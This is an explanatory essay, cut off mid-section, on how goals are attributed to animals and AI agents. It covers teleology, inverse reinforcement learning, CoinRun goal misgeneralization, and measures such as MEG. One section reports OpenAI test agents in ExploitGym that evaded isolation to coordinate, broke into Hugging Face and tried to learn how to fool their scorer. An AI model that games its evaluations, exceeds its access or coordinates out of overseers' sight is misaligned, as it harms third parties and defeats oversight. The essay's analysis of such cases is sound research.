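- *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

A cat crouches at a mouse-hole because crouching there tends to catch mice. Perhaps the cat has caught mice this way before, or its ancestors fed their kittens this way. Catching a mouse can therefore be the cat's goal even when there is no mouse to catch. Crouching also makes the cat's legs stiff, but stiff legs are not a goal, because the cat doesn't crouch because of this effect. Getting cream is a goal only if the cat has learned to crouch for it.

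However, some pursuits have no tendency to succeed. An alchemist may heat lead for twenty years to make gold, although heating lead doesn't tend to make gold. If we say that he heats it because he *thinks* it will, we put the goal in his thoughts and not in the tendency. The formula also fits things that have no goal. Christopher Boorse gave the example of a man who is too fat to exercise and stays fat because he doesn't. His fatness persists because it tends to prevent exercise, but he isn't fat in order to avoid exercise.

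The cat's history may not settle what its goal is, either. Every mouse it has caught was also small, furry and edible, so crouching has tended to bring it small furry things just as often as mice. We can't tell from those successes alone whether it is waiting for a mouse or for any small furry thing.

Andrew Woodfield argued in *Teleology* (1976) that something inside the creature must represent the goal. The central case requires a desire and a belief, as it did for Richard Taylor, but Woodfield also included animals and machines whose internal states are enough like wants and beliefs. Roderick Chisholm's *Intentional Inexistence* quotes the philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that every mental state is directed at an object, which need not be real. The cat can therefore want a mouse that isn't there, and the alchemist can want gold that he can't make.

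Woodfield's answer handles absent goals best, but we can't tell from it what a particular cat represents. The cat might represent a mouse, a meal or anything that darts out of a hole. To find out which it wants, we would probably have to put it in situations where a mouse, a meal and a darting toy require different movements, as Taylor's law suggests. It is also unclear whether a bacterium has anything enough like a want to qualify.

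### Working backward from behaviour to rewards

Computer scientists have a mathematical version of the problem with the cream. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, for example 1 for a room with a mouse-hole and 0 for any other room. In *reinforcement learning*, a machine uses trial and error to learn a policy that earns a lot of reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, an observer starts with the policy and tries to work out the rewards. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Amin and Singh restate this theorem in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) and ask how an experimenter could narrow down the possible reward functions.

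A house with two rooms is enough to show the problem. Every minute, the cat can stay where it is or change rooms. It always goes to the hall, where the mouse-hole is, and stays there. Call the reward for a minute in the hall *h* and the reward for a minute in the kitchen *k*, and use the same discount of 0.9 as on the five-cell strip. If the cat keeps to its policy, its total reward starting from the hall is

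*h* + 0.9*h* + 0.81*h* + … = 10*h*

Starting from the kitchen, it gets *k* for the first minute and then goes to the hall, for a total of *k* + 9*h*. The policy is optimal if being in the hall next is worth at least as much as being in the kitchen, so 10*h* must be at least *k* + 9*h*, which means *h* must be at least *k*.

| Kitchen reward *k* | Hall reward *h* | Total from the kitchen | Total from the hall |
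|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| −5 | −4 | −41 | −40 |
| 7 | 7 | 70 | 70 |

The cat's policy is optimal for all four rows. In the third row, the cat dislikes both rooms but dislikes the hall slightly less, and it behaves just like a cat that loves the hall.

Amin and Singh don't think the differences between the first three rows matter. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, never changes which behaviour is best in any environment. If we subtract each row's lowest reward and divide by its range, all three rows become 0 and 1. In the last row, however, the cat doesn't care where it is, so every policy is optimal for it, including this one. No series of experiments can rule out indifference, since an indifferent cat might happen to do anything.

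Amin and Singh call these kinds of ambiguity *representational* and contrast them with *experimental* ambiguity, where two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environment, but not in the one we have observed. For example, if we add a garden to the house and the cat still goes straight to the hall from wherever it is, we know that it likes the hall best, but not how it ranks the garden and the kitchen.

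An experimenter can find out by changing the house. Suppose we shut the hall, and the cat chooses the garden over the kitchen. We can call the kitchen's reward 0, the hall's 1 and the garden's *g*, which lies between them. While the cat is in the garden, we let it either stay there or go through a door that leads to the hall with probability *p* and otherwise to the kitchen. Whichever it does, it must then remain where it ends up for good. An ideal cat takes the door if *p* is greater than *g*. If it takes the door when *p* is one half, *g* is no more than one half, and we can try one quarter next. Each choice halves the remaining range, so ten choices fix *g* to within about a thousandth.

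Amin and Singh proved that if the experimenter can make any action lead anywhere, a small, logarithmic number of experiments will recover the whole reward function, apart from the representational ambiguities. They also gave a method for choosing nearly the most informative environments when the experimenter has only a fixed set. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), used several tasks to learn rewards that would also apply to new tasks. It noted that most earlier work had inferred rewards from a single fixed environment.

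These results assume that the agent always does what is best for it, but a real cat may stay in the garden because it has fallen asleep. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list other strong assumptions, including that the agent can see everything relevant and adapts perfectly to every new environment. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on large language models.

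The experimenter also has to decide what counts as a different state. If the hall contains both a warm radiator and a mouse-hole, we can find that the cat values "the hall" without knowing which of the two it likes. To find out, we need a house where the radiator and the mouse-hole are in different rooms.

### The coin at the end of the level

The video game CoinRun combined two possible goals in much the same way. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents trained on some levels could play new ones. The player's character started at the far left of each level and had to get past obstacles to a coin, which was the only source of reward. Because the coin was always at the far right, an agent could earn the same reward by going for the coin or by just going right.

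In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to collect a coin in 100,000 generated levels, over 200 million time steps. The coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent could still avoid enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

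An agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collects can mislead us about whether it is after the coin. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, while a baseline that ignored the coin got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at staying alive and not getting stuck.

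The agent might still have been heading for the end wall rather than just going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

The agent's network had two parts, an *actor* that chose its moves and a *critic* that estimated the value of each state. The designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, but the critic gave the highest values to states just before the wall, and across 950 images the coin's visibility made no discernible difference to those values. The actor, meanwhile, moved the agent right. Which goal the agent had may therefore depend on which part of it we mean.

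This is awkward for Wright's formula. In training, going right tended to get the coin, and training strengthened that behavior for this reason. By his formula, the trained agent goes right for the sake of the coin, yet it runs straight past the coin when the coin is somewhere else. Taylor's law gives the more natural answer that the goal is going right, because the agent does what going right requires. Woodfield would have us look for a representation of the goal inside the agent, but the critic's values would suggest that the goal is the wall.

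In another game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those where it had to pass through the red line on the way. Its training had rewarded yellow lines, so both choices fit the training equally well.

In a third game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, each of which took one key. Langosco and colleagues trained it on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. When they reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in the corner of the screen, which it already had, somewhat like a cat waiting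 at an empty mouse-hole.

### Did more varied training solve the problem?

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each training level. Their agent then managed to get coins placed anywhere in a level.

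As Langosco and colleagues point out, this is what we would expect from Amin and Singh's work. If a few levels place the coin somewhere other than the right-hand end, training can favour one goal over the other. But the designers have to think of the alternative goal before they can build such levels. Moving the coin doesn't show whether the agent is after coins or anything round and gold. To test that, the designers would have to add another round, gold object to the game.

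In 2026, Arghal and colleagues found a milder version of the keys problem in an agent built on the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They told it to walk to a goal square in a small maze. In one version, the maze contained a key but no door, so the key was useless. The agent reached the goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 per cent, and three quarters of its wasted moves took it toward the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs.

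The instructions explained what keys do, and this alone may have led the agent to treat a key as valuable, so these results don't show that the agent had keys as a goal in addition to the goal square. An experimenter could test this by describing the same object in the instructions as a pebble.

### What were OpenAI's agents after?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) tries to establish, among other things, why the agents broke in.

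In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to get into a target program through a specific flaw and bring back a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

The agents' likely motives were to steal solutions to their tasks and to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The break-in fits both, because an agent could have hoped to find either kind of information in Hugging Face's private data. METR concluded that the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer.

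The most direct evidence is the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, which is not available for a cat. METR looked at a hundred agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Those numbers are too close to show which motive was stronger. When METR looked for each agent's main motive, it found that this was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

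The agents' existing knowledge may be better evidence. Many were confident that their task was impossible, and often they were right, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be beaten through the intended flaw. An agent that believes this has little reason to look for a proper solution. The agents had also worked out the correct flags within hours of starting to exchange messages, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag the wrong way. Stolen flags would have been as useless to them as food is to the planner once its store is full, but they still needed to know about the scorer.

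The agents' behavior before and after the attack also suggests that they were trying to fool the scoring process. Most of their joint work before the attack had gone into ways of doing this, and the attack grew out of that work. Their interest in Hugging Face fell when the break-in turned up nothing useful about the scorer. However, this is weak evidence, because many agents' runs, including those of the main coordinators, ended at about the same time.

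The 60 and 30 per cent figures may be unreliable. Another AI system, GPT-5.6 Sol, sorted the motives, and METR didn't have time to check its work in detail. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR also says the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want records of other attempts for the clues they could contain about the scorer. Some agents had no clear plan and merely hoped to find something interesting. Also, an agent's written reasons may not be what caused its actions.

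Hundreds of agents worried about a check that didn't exist and spent days trying to get past it. OpenAI had never set up a scorer to read the record of their actions, and any agent could have got full marks by handing in the flag it had already worked out. Woodfield's account fits this case well, because the agents' belief in the check helps to explain what they did even though there was no check.

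This also suggests an experiment like moving the coin. OpenAI could convince new copies of the agents that nothing will read the record of their actions, and change nothing else. If the agents then handed in their flags and left Hugging Face alone, that would support METR's judgement. If they still attacked it, we would have to look for another motive. METR could not try this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, because OpenAI had already deactivated it.

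## How is goal-directedness measured from an AI agent's behaviour?

METR explained the break-in at Hugging Face by what the agents wanted and believed, much as we would explain a burglary. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we may explain anything this way if doing so helps us predict what it will do. He called this the *intentional stance*, which means treating a thing "as if it were a rational agent" with beliefs and desires. Under the *physical stance*, we instead predict what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of.

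*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a curve, so Newton's laws work better. For a thermostat, a mechanical description and a goal-based one are about equally good, because "if it's too cold, start heating" is as short as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". The third example is a game-playing computer, for which the paper uses the part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, that picks strong moves without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this part would be a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a lot.

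### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if we describe it by a rule that links inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if we describe it by what it is trying to maximise. The observer lists some possible devices and some possible agents, and starts by giving each list a probability of one half. The observer then works out how probable the observed movements would be under each list. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is

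*P*(agent | movements) = *P*(movements | agents) / [*P*(movements | agents) + *P*(movements | devices)]

We can try a simplified version on the board of twenty-five squares. Suppose the possible devices are all the fixed lists of eight moves. With four directions, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 lists, which we treat as equally likely. Each possible agent has one of the four corners as its goal, never makes a mistake, and chooses at random between equally good moves.

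Suppose we watch the clockwork machine go four squares east and then four north, from A1 to the sugar on E5. Exactly one list produces this path, so the path's probability for a device is 1/65,536. An agent that wants E5 has two equally good moves on each of the first four squares and only one after that, so it takes this path with a probability of 1/16. Only one agent in four wants E5, so the probability for agents as a whole is 1/64. The calculation therefore favours an agent by 1,024 to 1, even though the machine is clockwork.

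We can correct the mistake with a second run. If we start the machine on E1, it spends its first four moves pushing against the eastern edge of the board. None of the agents we listed would do that, but the fixed list of moves predicts this behaviour exactly.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had one balloon as its goal but sometimes made a wrong move. The possible devices reacted only to what was in front of them and to their own last move, and they could follow over a hundred trillion different rules. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agents came out about 900 times as probable as the devices. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the devices came out hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agents. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when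 36 would have been enough, still counted as an agent. Another triangle that set off toward one balloon and then turned toward a different one counted as a device until Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change their goals occasionally.

They also made the triangle move at random for a hundred steps, and the method gave a 92 per cent probability that it was a device. Both of the descriptions that the method compared fitted these moves badly, and "device" was only the less bad of the two. Assuming that every direction was equally likely would have predicted the moves about twenty times better than the devices did.

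The result also depends on what the observer puts on the lists. If no device on the list can smell, the scent-follower will probably count as an agent, because only the sugar explains where it goes. If devices can sense scent, one short rule describes the scent-follower completely. The list of devices could even include every possible computer program. Some of those programs plan routes to a goal, so we could redescribe any agent as a device by adding a limited amount of complexity to the description. Orseau and colleagues recognised this problem and suggested giving less weight to programs that take a long time to run.

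### How well does a goal predict a mouse?

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it proposes a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), rather than a choice between two labels.

In their simplest example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese is on the left or right square with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. A *causal Bayesian network* represents this as a diagram, with arrows from each variable to the ones it directly affects, together with the probabilities. Here the variables are the cheese's position *S*, the mouse's move *D* and whether it gets the cheese *T*. *S* affects *D*, and both affect *T*. The observer then proposes that *D* is a decision and, as a hypothesis about the mouse, adds a utility function *U* that depends on *T*, for example +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

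To test the hypothesis, we need to know how a mouse that wants cheese would behave if it weren't perfect. For every average utility the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the policy that achieves it with as much randomness, or *entropy*, as possible. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond how well it does. For a single choice, these "softly optimal" policies have the form

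π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) = exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ<sub>*d*′</sub> exp(β · E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

The left-hand side is the probability of the move *d* when the cheese is at *s*. E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the average utility of that move, and the sum runs over all the available moves. The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how strongly the policy favours better moves. When β is 0, the policy is random, and as β grows, the policy gets closer to always choosing the best move. For a series of moves, the formula uses a softened version of the Bellman numbers, calculated backward from the last step.

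The score compares the predictions of the best-fitting policy in this family with those of pure chance:

MEG<sub>*U*</sub>(π) = max<sub>β</sub> E<sub>π</sub>[ Σ<sub>*D*</sub> ( log π<sub>β</sub>(*D* | Pa<sub>*D*</sub>) − log 1/|*D*| ) ]

Here π is the mover's actual policy, Pa<sub>*D*</sub> is what the decision depends on, and |*D*| is the number of options. We average over the mover's actual behaviour and add up the results for all its decisions.

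Suppose that the mouse moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. A softly optimal mouse does so with probability e<sup>β</sup>/(e<sup>β</sup> + e<sup>−β</sup>), which is 0.8 when β is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. The score is then

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

Scores are in *nats*, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. Other values of β predict this mouse less well. As a prediction of its behaviour, a policy that goes toward the cheese 90 per cent of the time would score 0.15, and one that does so 60 per cent of the time would score 0.10.

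| Moves toward the cheese | Best β | MEG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 0.69 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100% | ∞ | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues get the same scores for 80 and 100 per cent. Their score for the first mouse is right, but they label its best-fitting policy "0.8" as if that were the policy's average utility, which is actually 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

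At 0.19 nats of evidence per move, each move multiplies the odds in favour of the cheese hypothesis over pure chance by about 1.2 on average, so we need about 24 moves to reach odds of 100 to 1. If the mouse never misses, seven moves are enough.

MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying every utility by the same nonzero number, or adding the same amount to all of them, doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, a mouse that always gets the cheese would score higher if we raised the value of the cheese to 2 and lowered the value of its absence to −2. They also proved that the score is zero for random behaviour and for anything the mover can't affect, and that it is highest when the mover always takes a uniquely best action.

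The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes some sense, since the cheese's position predicts its movements equally well. But the score doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it unless we add a minus sign when the mouse does worse than chance, as MacDermott and colleagues suggest.

They also show that if a mover's decisions can affect a distant outcome only through some nearer state, and any utility function is allowed over either one, the mover must score at least as high for the nearer state as for the distant outcome. In their words, an agent directed toward next week "must also be goal-directed with respect to tomorrow". An observer can therefore find evidence of a remote end without waiting for it, but can't use MEG to tell a final goal from a stage on the way.

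### The measure on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right corner without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. Wind blows the agent one square too far upward 30 per cent of the time. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, the agent took a random action between 10 and 90 per cent of the time and the best action otherwise. Its goal-directedness was scored both with the true rewards and with an unknown utility function, for which a small neural network was used to find the rewards that best predicted the agent's actions. With 10 per cent randomness, the scores were 2.4 for the true rewards and 26.1 for the unknown utility function. With 50 per cent, they were 0.20 and 2.9, and with 90 per cent both were below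 0.1.

The drop from perfect behaviour is surprisingly large. In the other experiment, an agent that always took the best action scored 37.8 for the true rewards. A likely reason is that softly optimal policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas the random actions of the agent in this experiment were as likely to take it over the cliff as anywhere else. The score therefore depends on which mistakes an agent makes as well as how often it makes them.

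In that second experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four, and the true-reward score for a perfect agent went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and then 18.9. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the score generally fell because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence of aiming at it. This doesn't explain the small rise at the end. The unknown-utility score stayed between 32 and 36 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and rewards for those squares alone predicted its route better than the true rewards did. For the one-square goal, the unknown-utility score was 34.3, below the true-reward score of 37.8. If the network could represent the true rewards, its score should have been at least as high, but the method guarantees only a lower bound.

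The scores also depend on which variables we measure. If we let the utility function depend on the mover's own actions, every mover that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the top score. The clockwork machine would count as perfectly directed toward going four squares east and four north. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues think we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes. But if a mover's goal involves something we haven't thought to measure, its score may be misleadingly low.

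MEG describes behaviour only in the situations where we observe it. In CoinRun's original levels, for example, an agent that went right would have scored well both for getting the coin and for going right.

### If the ice sent the mouse the other way

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues' method considers only what a system actually does, so it may mistake the rock for an agent. They also point out that a system with one choice between left and right has too few possible behaviours for a description of its goal to be shorter than a direct description of what it does.

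Their example is another mouse, in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose only 75 per cent of the time and slides the other way the rest of the time. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75 per cent of the time. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that wants the cheese, and has had time to learn about the new ice, should change its choice, but one that merely has a habit of choosing right will carry on.

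The experimenter can also test whether the mouse wants something for its own sake or only as a means to something else. If the cheese now appears regardless of where the mouse stands, a mouse that wants only cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese. MEG can't distinguish between these two kinds of goal.

To pass Kenton and colleagues' test, a mover must change its policy, not just its path. When we move the sugar, the scent-follower takes a new path but still follows the same rule of going where the scent is stronger. If we cross its wires so that "east" takes it west, it will keep going the wrong way, so it fails the test. A thermostat fails for the same reason if we replace the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count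 the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement-learning network generally fails the test after training, but the training process passes.

This criterion fits Wright's requirement that behaviour occur because of what it tends to bring about, though it may seem too strict, since a homing torpedo also fails it. The thermostat's behaviour depends on its effects because its designers made it so.

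The test requires a great deal from the experimenter, who must:

- list the relevant variables, including something the agent cares about or something that leads to it;
- separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse is, from the rules that govern them, such as how slippery the ice is;
- be able to change each rule in any way;
- let the agent learn about each change before recording its policy, which for a mouse means many repeated trials.

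The guarantee that the method finds the right agents also assumes that they always respond in the best way and break ties in the same way. A real mouse that wants the cheese might fail the test if it is slow to learn about the ice.

MacDermott and colleagues object that we can draw the same mouse and cheese with or without separate variables for the rules, and the method finds an agent only when those variables are included. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. However, they admit that a real goal should still predict behaviour when conditions change, and they suggest combining their score with Kenton and colleagues' interventions.

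Language models should be easier to test than mice, because we can tell them in one sentence that something has changed. Convincing new copies of OpenAI's agents that nothing reads the record of their actions would be one such test.

### Can't or won't?

A language model may fail at a task because it lacks the skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has. MEG doesn't separate the two, and a clumsy mouse that tries hard gets a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measured each model's skills first. They define its goal-directedness as

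GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

All three results are averages. In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 centimetres, full use of the model's skills would average 17, and the model's towers average 16.2, then its goal-directedness is (16.2 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.6. A model that measures the blocks badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

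Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. The models gave written commands to measure, lift and stack them. A measurement has a typical error of 10 per cent, so measuring each block once will make a 9.5-centimetre block seem taller than a 10-centimetre one about 36 per cent of the time. Averaging sixteen measurements of each block reduces this to about 7 per cent.

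There are four main tasks. In *Information Gathering*, the model measures the blocks and builds the tallest two-block tower. In *Cognitive Effort*, it knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. *Plan and Execute* adds building the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that an action goes wrong and a 20 per cent chance that a distracting Wikipedia passage appears. The fourth task combines the other three.

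Everitt and colleagues measured the skills in separate tests. For the tall tower, they asked each model only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. To show how well the model could have done, they then simulated 10,000 builders that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with thirty runs for each task and number of blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most goal-directed, with Gemini 1.5 Pro close behind. But most models did not make full use of their skills, and even the best two seemed to fall slightly short of doing so whenever they had to measure the blocks.

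Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a requested tower almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they did no better than the other models at the Plan and Execute task, so their goal-directedness was lower.

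The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a test where a fifteen-block tower kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues concluded that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model and differs from its ability.

The low scores might reflect a missing skill rather than unwillingness, since combining several skills may be a skill in itself. But Everitt and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning nearly always showed the right approach, although the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best. The greater length of the tasks didn't explain the drop either. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. This suggests that effort was part of the problem,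 since neither message contained any information about blocks. Even with encouragement, the model stayed well below what its skills allowed.

These tests measure only how hard a model pursues the goal in its instructions. If training has also taught it to keep its answers short, taking one measurement per block may serve that other goal well. Arghal and colleagues, whose 2026 maze study also looked inside the model, raise the more serious problem that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of a good goal as systems become more capable. A system with a different goal may behave well when that is useful to it, so it could also get a high score in Blocksworld.

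### What the observer has to choose

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a system fits the model an observer has chosen.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections are about special cases. If the maze has no cheese, no policy does better than wandering at random, so a mouse that wanders at random seems to be pursuing cheese perfectly. The same is true if a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG is zero in both cases, because when every policy does equally well, the only softly optimal policy is the random one. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score in these cases, so all behaviour counts as equally goal-directed.

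We can answer this by treating the score as evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues do. Watching a mouse in an empty maze gives us no evidence about whether it wants cheese. The cat waiting at an empty mouse-hole would also score zero for catching mice if we watched it only there, even though it wants a mouse. To get evidence of that, we would have to watch it somewhere with mice.

Their objection about detail is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese now, or just relief from hunger. Each time we settle one question, we can ask a finer one. Moving the possible goals apart, as with the cream and the mouse, can only distinguish between goals that somebody has already thought of, and no experiment will produce a complete list.

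They also point out that the usual models have one agent in an environment that doesn't react to it. If two mice race for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do. Working this out for both quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible moves grows. An observer could treat one mouse's policy as a fixed part of the other's environment. This works only while that policy stays fixed, which it wouldn't among hundreds of agents sending each other messages.

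Looking inside the system might avoid some of these choices, though Rajcic and Søgaard doubt it. They trained up to a thousand simple networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals aren't directly encoded, because many different sets of weights can do the same job. But a probe reads a network's activity while it runs, so this experiment doesn't show that probes would also fail.

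The methods rely on the observer in different ways.

| Method | Variables | Goals | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | What a device can sense | A list of possible goals | The one observed |
| MacDermott and colleagues | Which are decisions and which are targets | One utility function, or a class of them | The situations the policy reaches |
| Kenton and colleagues | All of them, and which ones are rules | Worked out from the listed variables | Every change the experimenter can make |
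| Everitt and colleagues | The skills a task requires | The one in the instructions | Blocksworld |

Rajcic and Søgaard are right that none of these methods identifies a goal without such choices, but that doesn't make the results arbitrary. Speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, since a passenger sitting still on a train is moving fast relative to the track. Two people who choose the same frame will still agree on the speed. Similarly, anyone who uses MacDermott and colleagues' mouse and their utility function will get 0.19. Problems arise when someone reports the number without the choices behind it.

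Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions, but they would rather simulate many agents interacting and watch for features such as persistence. Such simulations would show behaviour in a richer setting, but an observer would still have to decide what the agents were persisting toward.

### Same record, opposite treatments

Even if everyone agrees about a system's goal, its behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what we can predict about an AI's behaviour in a new environment after watching it in another. They assume that the observer knows the AI's goal, that the AI always does what its world model implies is best, and that it is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it was observed.

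In their example, an AI chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B, and tries to cure as many patients as possible. There are five equally common types of patient, and two of the types have good blood pressure. Treatment A cures two types and treatment B cures three. The AI knows all this, so it prefers B. Now some patients start taking another drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues describe two world models that the AI might have:

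| | Cured by A | Cured by B |
|---|---|---|
| Without the drug, both models | 2 in 5 | 3 in 5 |
| With the drug, first model | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| With the drug, second model | 4 in 5 | 2 in 5 |

The two models agree about every patient who isn't taking the drug. They differ only about what would happen to the three types of patient with poor blood pressure if their blood pressure became good, which nobody has seen. An AI with the first model would give treatment B to patients on the drug, and an AI with the second would give them treatment A. Watching an AI treat any number of patients who aren't on the drug wouldn't show which model it has.

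Bellot and colleagues also proved exactly when an observer can rule out a treatment. In a case like this one, we can be sure the AI won't choose A for patients on the drug if two proportions add up to more than 1. One is the proportion of ordinary patients who have good blood pressure and recover on B. The other is the proportion who have good blood pressure and don't recover on A. Here they are 2/5 and 1/5, which add up to only 3/5. If nine in ten ordinary patients had good blood pressure, and B cured all of those while A cured none, the total would be 1.8 and we could rule out A. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to what the AI will do when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

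This limit applies to all the methods above if we use them to predict behaviour in untested conditions. It is a further problem besides the ambiguity of rewards, because here we can't predict the AI's choice even though we know its goal exactly.

Despite this limit, we could still test the new conditions by giving the AI simulated patients who are taking the drug and seeing which treatment it chooses, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues recommend. That would settle the question only for this drug. If we can't test every drug beforehand, we would need to find out which model of the patients the AI is using.

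## Must a system that acts as if it had a goal contain one?

We would have to look inside an AI to find out which model of its patients it is using, and it may not have one. It might instead pick treatments from an enormous list, with a line for every combination of patient and drug. If the list were complete, nobody could tell from the prescriptions that the AI was using a list instead of a model.

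### A table with 700 trillion rows

For the board of twenty-five squares, such a list, written as a table, would have nearly 700 trillion rows. Each of the forty borders between neighbouring squares may or may not have a wall, which gives about 1.1 trillion layouts, and each layout needs a row for every combination of the mover's square and the sugar's square. Suppose the planner fills in the best move on each row. We add an instruction to stay put when the store of sugar is full, and we install the table in a new machine that gets the same information about the board as the planner.

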